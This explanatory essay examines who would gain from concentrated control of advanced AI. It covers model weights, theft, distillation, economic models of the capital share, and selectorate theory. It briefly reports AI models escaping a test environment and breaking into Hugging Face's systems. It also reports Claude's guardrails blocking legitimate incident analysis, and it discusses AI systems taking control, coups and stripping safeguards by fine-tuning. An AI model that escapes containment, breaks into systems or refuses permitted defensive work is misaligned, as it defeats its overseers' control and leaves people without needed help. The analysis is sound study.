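# Who Would Benefit from Concentrated Control of Advanced AI, and Could a Small Elite Keep It from Being Copied or Stolen?

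## Models, weights and the ways they are copied

Concentrated control of advanced AI would mean that a small elite of owners, executives or officials directs the most capable AI systems and takes most of the gains. People who own little besides their labour now receive a large part of national income as wages. The worry is that if AI can do most work cheaply, that money may go instead to the owners of the models and of the chips that run them, who may gain political influence as a result. All of this assumes that the elite can stop everyone else from copying, stealing or matching what they have. Whether they can depends partly on what an AI model consists of, what a person needs to run one, and what a rival obtains when an ability spreads.

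### Training, running and the weights file

Current AI models are neural networks, large sets of simple processing units arranged in layers, with connections between them. Every connection has a strength, and that strength is a number. These numbers are the model's weights. (Engineers also say "parameters", a slightly wider term that most people in the field use for the same thing.)

Training sets the weights. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a broad but rough "base model". In post-training, developers refine that model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers,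 which takes less computing and more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference means running a finished model. The weights no longer change, and chips combine them with the user's question to produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This is far cheaper than training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and gave an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens for inference. At that rate, $78 million would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Many newer models generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which raises the cost of each question, but the gap between training and inference costs explains why a finished model is worth stealing.

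What a thief would take is a file. Its approximate size follows from a short formula:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8 because a byte has eight bits. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its Hugging Face page, *Kimi K3*. At 16 bits each, a common precision, they take up 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 trillion bytes, or 5.6 terabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes.

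The 5.6-terabyte version is hypothetical, since Moonshot never released one. The company trained K3 to work at 4 bits, so the smaller version is not a degraded copy. A listing on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open models, shows 1.56 terabytes in 118 ordinary files, the larger ones about 17 gigabytes each. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by the site's user hudabey, attributes most of the excess over the formula to the extra bytes that the 4-bit format needs for scaling its 2.72 trillion parameters, and to the remaining parameters, which are stored at 16 bits. The files would all fit on a two-terabyte portable drive.

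Running K3 takes more hardware than storing it. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It uses 16 of its 896 specialised blocks at a time, and about 104 billion parameters in total. This reduces computation but does not shrink the file, and because different tokens use different blocks, all of them must be readily accessible. The compatible machine listed on K3's page is a Dell data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips.

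### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and sells only access. Customers use it through an application such as a chatbot, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The developer sees this traffic, sets the price, decides which requests the model will refuse, and can change or withdraw the model quickly.

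That discretion affected the response to an attack in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but their safety guardrails blocked a large part of the work. Hugging Face made more progress with a version of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

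GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, which means anyone may download, run and modify their weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The term "open source", which people often use for these models, therefore overstates what users get. Most releases come with a licence that developers have trouble enforcing. Chinese military researchers, for example, allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence forbade military use.

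Release is also irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it. Users can also strip out an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. Whether developers should publish weights at all is still politically disputed.

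As of December 2026, the strongest models on general sale, known as frontier models, are closed and come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and others, and trail the frontier models by some months. When Moonshot launched K3 in July, it wrote on its Kimi site that the model still trailed the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

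### Four routes by which an ability spreads

An ability that one developer has built can reach others through copied weights, distillation, leaked know-how, or independent rediscovery. What others obtain varies greatly by route.

Of the ways to copy a model, copying its weights file yields the most for the least effort. The developer may have published the file, or an insider or hacker may have stolen it, which security specialists call exfiltration. Copying does not degrade the model. By 29 July 2026, two days after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the K3 weights, hudabey had converted the model to another file format and posted a script for checking samples of the copy against the original, byte for byte. The new holder gets everything the model could do on the day of the copy without paying for training. RAND lists only two further requirements: chips for inference, and the architecture,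 meaning the layout of the network, which a thief might infer from the weights. Suitable software is a smaller obstacle, though llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, could not yet run the K3 conversion when hudabey posted it. The file comes without the training data, the training code or the people who wrote it, so the holder cannot produce a successor from it alone, and it becomes outdated as the original developer builds newer models.

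Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to imitate the answers. This requires only ordinary paid access to the teacher, not a copy of its weights. Developers often do this legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but they can also do it to a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade work against set criteria, and those grades could serve as the reward signal in DeepSeek's own post-training.

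Distillation can be very cheap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, and DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model with outputs from its reasoning model R1. That figure excludes the cost of pre-training V3. The developer of a student model needs a decent base model, and the student learns mainly the abilities that the developer's questions draw out of the teacher. The teacher's safeguards probably do not carry over. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot by itself push a student past the frontier.

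Distillation is also hard for the seller of a closed model to prevent, because the answers customers pay for are what a distiller needs to imitate the model. The developer can ban accounts and watch for suspicious patterns, but it cannot earn money from the model without giving out some of those answers.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, can leak through code, documents and people. They are harder to guard than weights. RAND observes that an architecture contains much less information than a weights file, that many more employees need to know it, and that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Such insights let a developer do more with the same chips. Moonshot estimates that K3's new design, together with better training and data recipes, made it use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. A rival who learned such recipes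 could also use them in later models, which a stolen weights file would not allow. The rival would still have to assemble the data, find the chips and pay for the training run.

In independent rediscovery, a second developer builds a comparable model without taking anything from the first, except perhaps the knowledge that it can be done. The newcomer pays the full cost of development and ends up with its own weights, its own methods and the staff to improve them. The first developer cannot prevent this through security or contracts. A possible example is DeepSeek's R1, released with open weights in early 2025, which had scores comparable to those of OpenAI's closed reasoning model, o1, on several tests.

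Outsiders have trouble telling whether a laboratory distilled another developer's model or developed similar abilities through its own research. Anthropic argues that the fast progress of the Chinese laboratories it names depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with those laboratories and supports the export controls that its argument defends. A closed developer can slow rivals by restricting access to its model if they catch up mainly by distilling, but this would achieve little if they catch up through their own research.

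### What an elite would have to hold

Different people can hold the model, the chips, and political authority, and at present they mostly do. Discussions of who "controls AI" tend to treat these three assets as one.

In mid-June 2026, the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at first by forbidding foreign nationals to use them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. Anthropic owned the weights throughout but could not decide who used them. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) compares that episode with the arrival of K3 a month later. A government can forbid companies on its territory to host a downloaded model, but there is no single supplier it can order to switch the model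 off everywhere.

Some developers train on their own chips and others rent them; Anthropic has announced a deal for computing capacity with SpaceX. Whoever owns the chips therefore has some hold over the owner of a model, and a firmer one over anyone who has merely copied it, because every way a model can spread requires a data centre. A stolen file needs chips to run, while leaked insights and rediscovery require enough chips for a whole training run. Sources differ on how far chip supply limits distillation. Anthropic maintains that distillation at scale takes advanced chips, so limits on chip sales still constrain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that distillation, along with ways of spreading training across many sites, has made many projects less dependent on large central installations. Both can be true, since a project may need fewer chips than before and still need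 more than it can get.

"Benefit" also has two senses. One is income from access fees, chip rentals and rising share prices. The other is the power to decide what other people may do, by refusing them a model, setting its rules, or commanding the systems that an army or civil service relies on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could concentrate a great deal of power in this sense if their developers keep the weights closed.

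Power over an AI model and income from it can go to different people. Moonshot gave up control over who runs K3 when it published the weights, but it still charges for access to the copy on its own servers. An official who can ban a model may earn nothing from it. In a price war among several closed developers, most of the income could go to customers through lower prices, while a few executives kept the power to refuse service.

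If a few people control the most capable AI, who gains income and power, and who loses them? And can those few keep control once others try to copy, steal or match their AI?

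## Economic theory: who earns when machines do the work

Economists split national income into the labour share, which people earn by working, and the capital share, which they earn by owning things. Capital here means everything productive apart from people, such as buildings, equipment, software, chips and robots. A small elite would take most of the gains from AI if the capital share grew very large and a few people owned most of the capital. Economists have modelled both conditions, but the results depend on the models' assumptions.

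### Why machines used to raise wages

In December 2025, Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel set out a widely discussed version of the worry in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or taxes interrupt the process. Rich people save more than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings, so their fortunes grow faster.

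Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each extra hammer adds less to output than the one before, and its owner can charge less for it. Extra hammers also make workers relatively scarce, so employers pay more for labor. When rich people accumulated capital, they therefore lowered the return on all capital, including what they already owned, and raised wages. To that extent, their saving corrected the inequality it caused.

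The evidence for this is fairly strong. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which the essay cites, found that firms cannot easily replace workers with capital, at least in the United States. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the bottleneck. Growth in the richest countries has also been roughly steady for centuries. If capital could expand output without workers, each technological advance could have permanently raised the growth rate.

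Full automation would end the correction. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is plentiful. People might still work, but robots that need no operators stay useful even when they outnumber people, and they can build more robots. Returns then stay high however much capital there is, and the share of income going to owners of capital rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel don't say when this will happen.

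How unequal incomes become then depends on who owns the capital. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75 as wages became less important. But poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to data centres or robot factories. They therefore suggest an income Gini of something like 0.95, even if everyone from then on saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

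People won't all save at the same rate, though. If two investors start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year, but one reinvests everything while the other spends half the return, the first will be about ten times as rich after 50 years. In the past, the second investor's children could have caught up by working or by founding a company. After full automation, wages would be too small a part of total income for them to catch up by working, and machines that somebody already owns would start the new companies.

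Returns would differ too, partly because ordinary savers mostly cannot buy shares in private companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Outsiders have trouble valuing a secret, and explaining it to them may destroy its value. Only large investors can pay for a private inspection. A firm might also skip the expense of a stock-market listing if a handful of people owned nearly all the money it could hope to raise.

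Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have caught up by importing machines for their underused workers, and if machines no longer need workers, each country's income would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. The essay proposes a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because robot factories could move anywhere. It calls this "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. However, the essay acknowledges in a footnote that taxing consumption could also even out after-tax incomes without changing who owns the capital.

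### The arithmetic of the capital share

Whether accumulating capital raises or lowers the capital share depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ, or sigma), which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 20% more, σ is 2.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build on the standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With two inputs it reads:

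Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight. In a competitive market a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which is a × (Y/K)^(1 − ρ). Multiplying by K gives the total income of capital owners, and dividing that by Y gives their share:

capital share = a × (K/Y)^ρ = a × K^ρ ÷ [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]

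If σ is below 1, capital's share falls as capital grows, because ρ is negative and K^ρ shrinks. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the share rises.

Take an economy with one unit of capital, one unit of labour and a = 0.3. Output is 1 and the capital share is 30%. Now multiply capital by 100 and leave everything else alone. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and K^ρ is 0.01:

capital share = 0.003 ÷ (0.003 + 0.7) ≈ 0.4%

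If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 10:

capital share = 3 ÷ (3 + 0.7) ≈ 81%

By the same reasoning, the wage equals (1 − a) × (Y/L)^(1/σ). It starts at 0.7. When σ is 2, output grows to 3.7 × 3.7 = 13.69, and the wage grows 3.7-fold to 0.7 × 3.7 = 2.59.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital share after | Output, as a multiple of the start | Wage, as a multiple | Total capital income, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
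| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 30% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 81% | 13.7 | 3.7 | 37 |
| Infinite | 98% | 30.7 | 1.0 | 100 |

Workers are better off in the third row, where they receive 19% of income, than in the first, where they receive nearly all of it. The labour share falls whenever total income grows faster than wages, even if wages are rising. In the last row, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and a hundredfold increase in capital does not change the wage.

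### When wages would fall

More capital never lowers the wage in this formula. For the wage to fall, machines have to compete with workers for something scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) models this by adding machine labour (M) directly to human labour (H), so that output depends on ordinary capital and on the sum H + M.

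In a simple case, output is Y = K^0.3 × (H + M)^0.7, where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. With one unit each of capital and human labour and no machines, the wage is 0.7. Adding machines that do the work of one more unit of people lowers the wage by 19%, to 0.57, because twice as much labour now shares the same buildings and equipment. Korinek and Stiglitz show that, for each small addition of machine labour, the owners of existing capital do nothing to earn their gain, which exactly equals what existing workers lose.

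If investors then double the buildings and equipment as well, the wage returns to its starting level of 0.7. But output has doubled, so people's share of it has fallen from 70% to 35%. Korinek and Stiglitz cite work by Berg and colleagues in which this adjustment may take decades after a major labour-saving change.

If K is land, which stays fixed at one unit because its supply can't be expanded, and machines multiply the labour supply a hundredfold, the wage falls by 75% and landowners' income becomes 25 times as large. Even where pay holds up, workers may lose out as richer people outbid them for homes near city centres. Low wages in the long run therefore result mostly from scarce resources, while losses in the meantime depend on how fast automation happens.

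*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how this might look by 2030. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, and the workers it displaces have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of the three scenarios, AI performs 4% of tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6% larger than it would otherwise have been, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher, the labour share falls from 60% to 45.2%, and capital income rises by 81.4%, according to figures The State of AI takes from a table in the technical report. Workers' combined pay rises by just 0.5%, and that nearly flat total can include many people who lost a good job and took a worse one. The paper doesn't present these scenarios as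 forecasts.

### How far the capital share could rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute capital for labor, but he argues that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It might climb to 60% or 80% and stop.

He sees two ways for the labour share to vanish. One is perfect substitution, which he says makes labour worthless. That is a stronger claim than the formula supports. In the last row of the table, workers keep their old wage, and it falls only if the machines that compete with them get cheaper. The other way is for capital to grow without end, which can happen only if its return always stays above what investors require. They require 3–5% a year for waiting, by Albrecht's estimate, plus whatever value their machines lose each year.

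That loss of value could be large. Chips wear out slowly, but the same progress that makes machines good at replacing people also quickly makes older chips obsolete. Albrecht suggests that chips lose perhaps 5% of their value a year to physical decay and another 20–30% to obsolescence, so an investor might need a return of about 33% a year just to break even.

In the worked example, the outcome depends on the return investors require. With σ at 2, and with capital and a year's output measured in the same units, the return on capital starts at 30%, falls to 11% after the hundredfold increase in capital, and can never fall below 9%. If machines lost value only through wear, at 5% a year, and savers wanted 3% on top, the required return would be 8%. Because this is below the 9% floor, capital would accumulate forever and the labour share would shrink towards zero. If the required return were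 33%, above the initial 30%, investors would not maintain their initial capital.

However, the example holds technology fixed, and better technology could raise the return on new machines as fast as it makes old ones obsolete. Trammell and Patel discuss interest rates as high as 100%. We can't tell from theory which effect would be stronger. The answer may not matter much for the question of an elite, because if a few people own most of the capital, a capital share of 80% would already give them most of the income.

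Albrecht's second objection, to the tax, is stronger. If savers would rather spend their money than accept less than a given return after tax, a tax on capital income leads them to build less capital until its pre-tax return has risen enough to offset the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. Coordination between governments stops capital from moving abroad, but it doesn't prevent this drop in saving.

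If savers in the σ = 2 economy insist on the 11.1% that capital pays after its hundredfold increase, a 20% tax on capital income means capital has to earn 13.9% before tax. It earns that only once the stock has shrunk from 100 units to about 19, which lowers the wage from 2.59 to about 1.39. The tax raises about 0.51 per worker, so workers end up a quarter worse off even if the government gives them all the revenue. The loss is this large because capital already receives 81% of income. At the original 30% share, the same tax would lower wages by about 8%.

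Real savers are probably less rigid than that, and the figures quickly become less extreme if some of them would accept a lower return. Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would slow growth, but they still support it. In the world they describe, wages are already a negligible part of income, so workers have little to lose from the tax. Albrecht's warning applies to the years before wages fall to that level, and there could be many of them.

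### Whether ownership would survive

All of these calculations assume that the owners of capital keep it. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the argument's assumptions: that people remain the main holders of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions when machines outthink them, and that courts and governments go on respecting property claims of any size. He says the conclusion about inequality is basic maths if all of this holds, but he doesn't accept that it will. He argues that the best investors among AI systems would end up with most property if AI systems may own it, and that they would find it hard to do business at all if they may not. He also accuses Albrecht of asking how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it already has.

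Ben Thompson starts from a more optimistic view but has a similar doubt. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be controlled by people under 2025 property law. He considers a loss of human control more realistic, and he expects ideas about property to change considerably if machines do bring abundance.

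Shareholders depend on others to enforce their claims. If enforcement fails, an elite that relies on its shares would lose its income to whoever controls the machines, which might be AI systems, an army, or a small group of people who never owned a share. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to be in charge by default, but allows that a limited group of people might be instead.

Stratechery also questions whether paid work would disappear. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in farming. Two centuries later 1% did, and workers had moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have described. Thompson thinks people will go on paying for art, company and performance because a person provides them. That could well keep labour's share of income above zero without spreading income very widely. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to Trammell and Patel's essay, notes that the share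 might settle below 5%, or that a few star entertainers might earn nearly all of it.

### Which owners would collect

Owners of "capital" have quite different prospects. The developer of a model owns information, which any number of people can use at once. Korinek and Stiglitz explain that an innovator can charge for information only by excluding others from it, through secrecy, patents or copyright. The innovator earns an economic rent, meaning income beyond what the innovation cost, if few firms are able to compete. When many can, competition reduces the expected rent to zero, although a few firms may still win enormous sums while the others lose what they invested.

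Copying destroys the rent from information. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. They argue that the gains go to whoever has the money and machinery to exploit information at scale. They worry mainly about journalists, researchers and artists, whose work trains the models, but the same logic applies to AI developers when rivals distil their models.

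Chip owners are in a stronger position, at least in the model of Growiec and colleagues. In that model, output needs both hardware (physical capital, including computers and robots) and instructions, which come from people or AI software, and neither can easily replace the other. Once AI can do without people, its owner can copy it onto every available machine, so instructions become plentiful and hardware limits output. Suppose hardware starts with 30% of income and the elasticity of substitution between hardware and instructions is 0.5. If instructions grow a hundredfold while hardware stays the same, the hardware share rises to 98%. Software owners might do very well for a while, but their share tends to zero in the long run.

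This result depends on software growing faster than hardware. If the two grew at the same rate, which the paper assumes elsewhere for the long run, then under the formula each would keep a constant share of income. The result also depends on inputs earning roughly what they contribute. A developer with no serious rival could charge far more than that, and hardware owners would have to pay. So whether the income goes to model owners or chip owners depends largely on whether others can copy the models.

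Landowners and energy producers are next in line to earn, after the chip owners. Trammell and Patel use an estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income now, and they expect this share to stay low for a long time. It would approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories began to fill the planet. The share rises that high sooner in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, because everything people can manufacture eventually becomes cheap, leaving only what they can't manufacture expensive.

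Early shareholders are a separate case because they can own part of any of these businesses. Much of an economy's growth comes from small firms that expand very fast, usually while they are still private, so the gains go to founders, early employees and private investors. Anyone who buys shares later pays a price that already includes expected profits. But the owners of a new technology may not receive most of the gains from it. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

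Those people were customers, and customers may gain most if developers compete hard. Stratechery questions whether it matters who owns the robots when everyone can have what they make. But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that price cuts mostly help people who already have spending power. They add that low-skilled workers who lose from an innovation might benefit more from public programmes funded by high taxes on rents.

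### What a tax would have to reach

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals for redistribution in one framework. They assume that AI serves human aims and that, without new policies, ownership of each kind of capital stays as unequal as it is now. They leave market power and saving behaviour unspecified, so they can rank policies but can't say how large a tax or payment should be.

Their preferred policy is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in income-producing assets. People must not be able to sell the stake, or a few owners would soon hold most of the assets again. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, can spread income just as widely if a tax on capital or computing hardware pays for it and the payment keeps pace with capital income. But the same few owners would keep the assets, and they would have every reason to hide their profits and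 lobby for smaller payments. Selling permits to build robots or data centres works much like a hardware tax, but the government collects the money before the machines exist, which makes evasion harder. A tax on the tokens that AI models process could help at first but does worst in the long run, because it falls on software, whose share of income shrinks.

A tax on spending avoids part of Albrecht's problem, since a constant rate doesn't discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that it may serve as a main source of revenue while AI displaces human labour. It would stop being enough once AI systems acted for themselves and used a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. They would then tax the systems directly. They treat setting the rate like deciding how much to harvest from a growing stock, and the answer depends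 on how heavily people discount the future.

Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reverses Growiec and colleagues' assumption about software. It simulates households, firms, a government and the rest of the world, and accounts for every payment between them. Robots earn an ordinary competitive return, and the owner of the AI collects a licence fee on top. Wossnig holds this fee constant at about an eighth of all output, which he considers cautious. If the fee instead rises as automation spreads, it reaches a quarter of output, or nearly half in the most extreme case.

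When a country owns its AI, the fee stays there, but few people receive it. In the simulation, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63 with no intervention. A wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income hardly changes it. The simulation assumes that the economy always runs at full capacity and values companies at the cost of their assets. It therefore leaves out rising share prices, which have created most AI fortunes so far, at least on paper. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in early shareholders.

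When a country imports its AI, the fee goes abroad and the foreign owners use it to buy up the country's capital. In Wossnig's main simulation runs, these owners end up with about 70% of that capital, or almost all of it if the fee keeps rising. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or tokens leave most of the fee untaxed, but a levy on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the payment as it leaves, would tax it. An importing country might also avoid the fee by running a free copy of a comparable model on its own chips, though the simulation doesn't include this option.

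## Political theory: whether rulers would still need everyone else

Like shareholders, rulers depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, officials to administer, taxpayers to pay and engineers to keep the machinery running. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a small elite can do to everyone else. AI workers that never refuse could remove that limit.

### Leverage from being needed

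Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. If a government harms the population its soldiers come from, those soldiers may stage a coup or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. Individual officers can ignore an order, civil servants have discretion over how they apply rules, and governments collect most tax because people comply without much coercion.

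Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence also shaped institutions. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. If so, governments serve their citizens both because citizens can vote them out and because governments can't function without them. Nobody has seen a government that citizens could vote out but that could function without them, so it's hard to say how much being needed matters.

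Big projects have needed many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, an article published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researcher who wrote it, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that labour is an unusual kind of valuable property because nobody can take it away from its owner. A government can imprison an engineer, but it will struggle to make her do good work.

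Drago and Laine (2025) note in *The Intelligence Curse* that rich people struggle to buy first-rate work because talent is rare, outsiders have trouble recognising it, and the most talented people often care more about their own projects than about a salary. An AI worker that can do the same job has none of these drawbacks, and anyone who can pay for the chips can run another copy.

But a ruler who replaces people with AI still depends on others. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) observes that AI raises a state's capacity while making its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A president whose army runs on a rented model needs the cooperation of a few suppliers instead of a million people. This is probably a good trade for the president, though a worse one if the suppliers are abroad. A government can put pressure on a few companies more easily than on a whole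 population, as the Trump administration did when it restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory gives a more exact account of whom a ruler needs. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines the theory's two main quantities. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a simple democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the coalition is just over half of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the coalition a few hundred generals and officials.

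Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or contracts, which only the recipients enjoy. Or they can provide public goods, such as roads and honest courts, which benefit everybody. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce the choice to how a leader divides a fixed budget.

Take a country of a million adults whose government has $1 billion to spend. A public health programme would cost $100 million and be worth $1,000 to each adult, or ten times its cost in total. A leader who cares only about staying in office compares that $1,000 with what each supporter would get if the coalition shared the $100 million instead. Among 500,001 voters the cash comes to $200 each, so the leader funds the programme. Among 1,000 insiders it comes to $100,000 each, so the leader hands out the cash. The two options are equal when

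W = cost of the programme ÷ value per person = $100 million ÷ $1,000 = 100,000

How much the leader has to hand out depends on what rivals offer. In Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, the speaker says a leader must pay the coalition just enough that its members wouldn't do better by defecting. Suppose a rival promises to spend the whole budget (R) on a new coalition of the same size, but can't say in advance who will be in it. A defector has a W ÷ S chance of a place worth R ÷ W, so on average defecting pays

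(W ÷ S) × (R ÷ W) = R ÷ S

If the party has 50,000 members, the leader can keep each of his 1,000 insiders loyal for $20,000. That costs him $20 million and leaves $980 million to spend as he likes. The insiders accept so little because 49,000 other members could take their places.

In the democracy, the rival does better by offering the programme too. A voter can then expect $1,000 in health care and an equal chance at the remaining $900 million, worth $900 on average. The leader has to match that total of $1,900.

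| Who keeps the leader in office | Selectorate | Coalition | Each supporter gets | Everyone else gets | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of voters | 1,000,000 | 500,001 | $1,900, of which $1,000 is health care | $1,000 in health care | About $450 million |
| Party insiders | 50,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | Nothing | $980 million |
| Ten insiders and AI, with many possible replacements | 50,000 | 10 | $20,000 | Nothing | $999.8 million |
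| Ten insiders and AI, with few possible replacements | 20 | 10 | $50 million | Nothing | $500 million |

(The democratic leader has so much left only because the example contains a single programme. With more programmes worth funding, the remainder would shrink.)

Now suppose AI takes over the work of 990 of the 1,000 insiders, and those 990 lose their payments. If 50,000 people could still replace the ten who remain, the leader keeps the savings and the ten gain nothing. The ten become rich only if hardly anyone else could do their work, for example because they hold the credentials that control the AI systems.

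Even people who expect to be part of an AI elite could be excluded from it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a possible outcome that they call "unitary leadership". Heads of state have had to rely on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and heads of companies have had to rely on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could let a leader bypass all of them. Most people who are powerful today would then lose their power, which 80,000 Hours finds somewhat reassuring because it gives them a reason to resist. But they may not resist, because each insider can hope to be among the few who keep their positions, and by the time the others are dismissed, the leader no longer needs their cooperation.

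The theory simplifies a great deal. It treats leaders as having no ideology, and nobody can measure the size of a real dictator's winning coalition with much confidence. In 2008 the political scientists who developed the theory accepted a criticism of how they had handled control variables in some of their statistical tests, but maintained that coalition size does predict the mix of public and private goods. The theory is still useful here because it separates people's economic value to a leader from their political value, which writers on AI often conflate. A citizen can be economically useless to a leader but politically indispensable. Pensioners, for example, pay little tax on wages, but democratic governments spend heavily on them.

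### A sudden seizure of power

In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine whether a small group could use AI to take over a state, which would be the most dramatic way for a coalition to shrink. The group might be company executives, soldiers, or politicians already in office. When politicians in office illegally extend their own power, it is called a self-coup.

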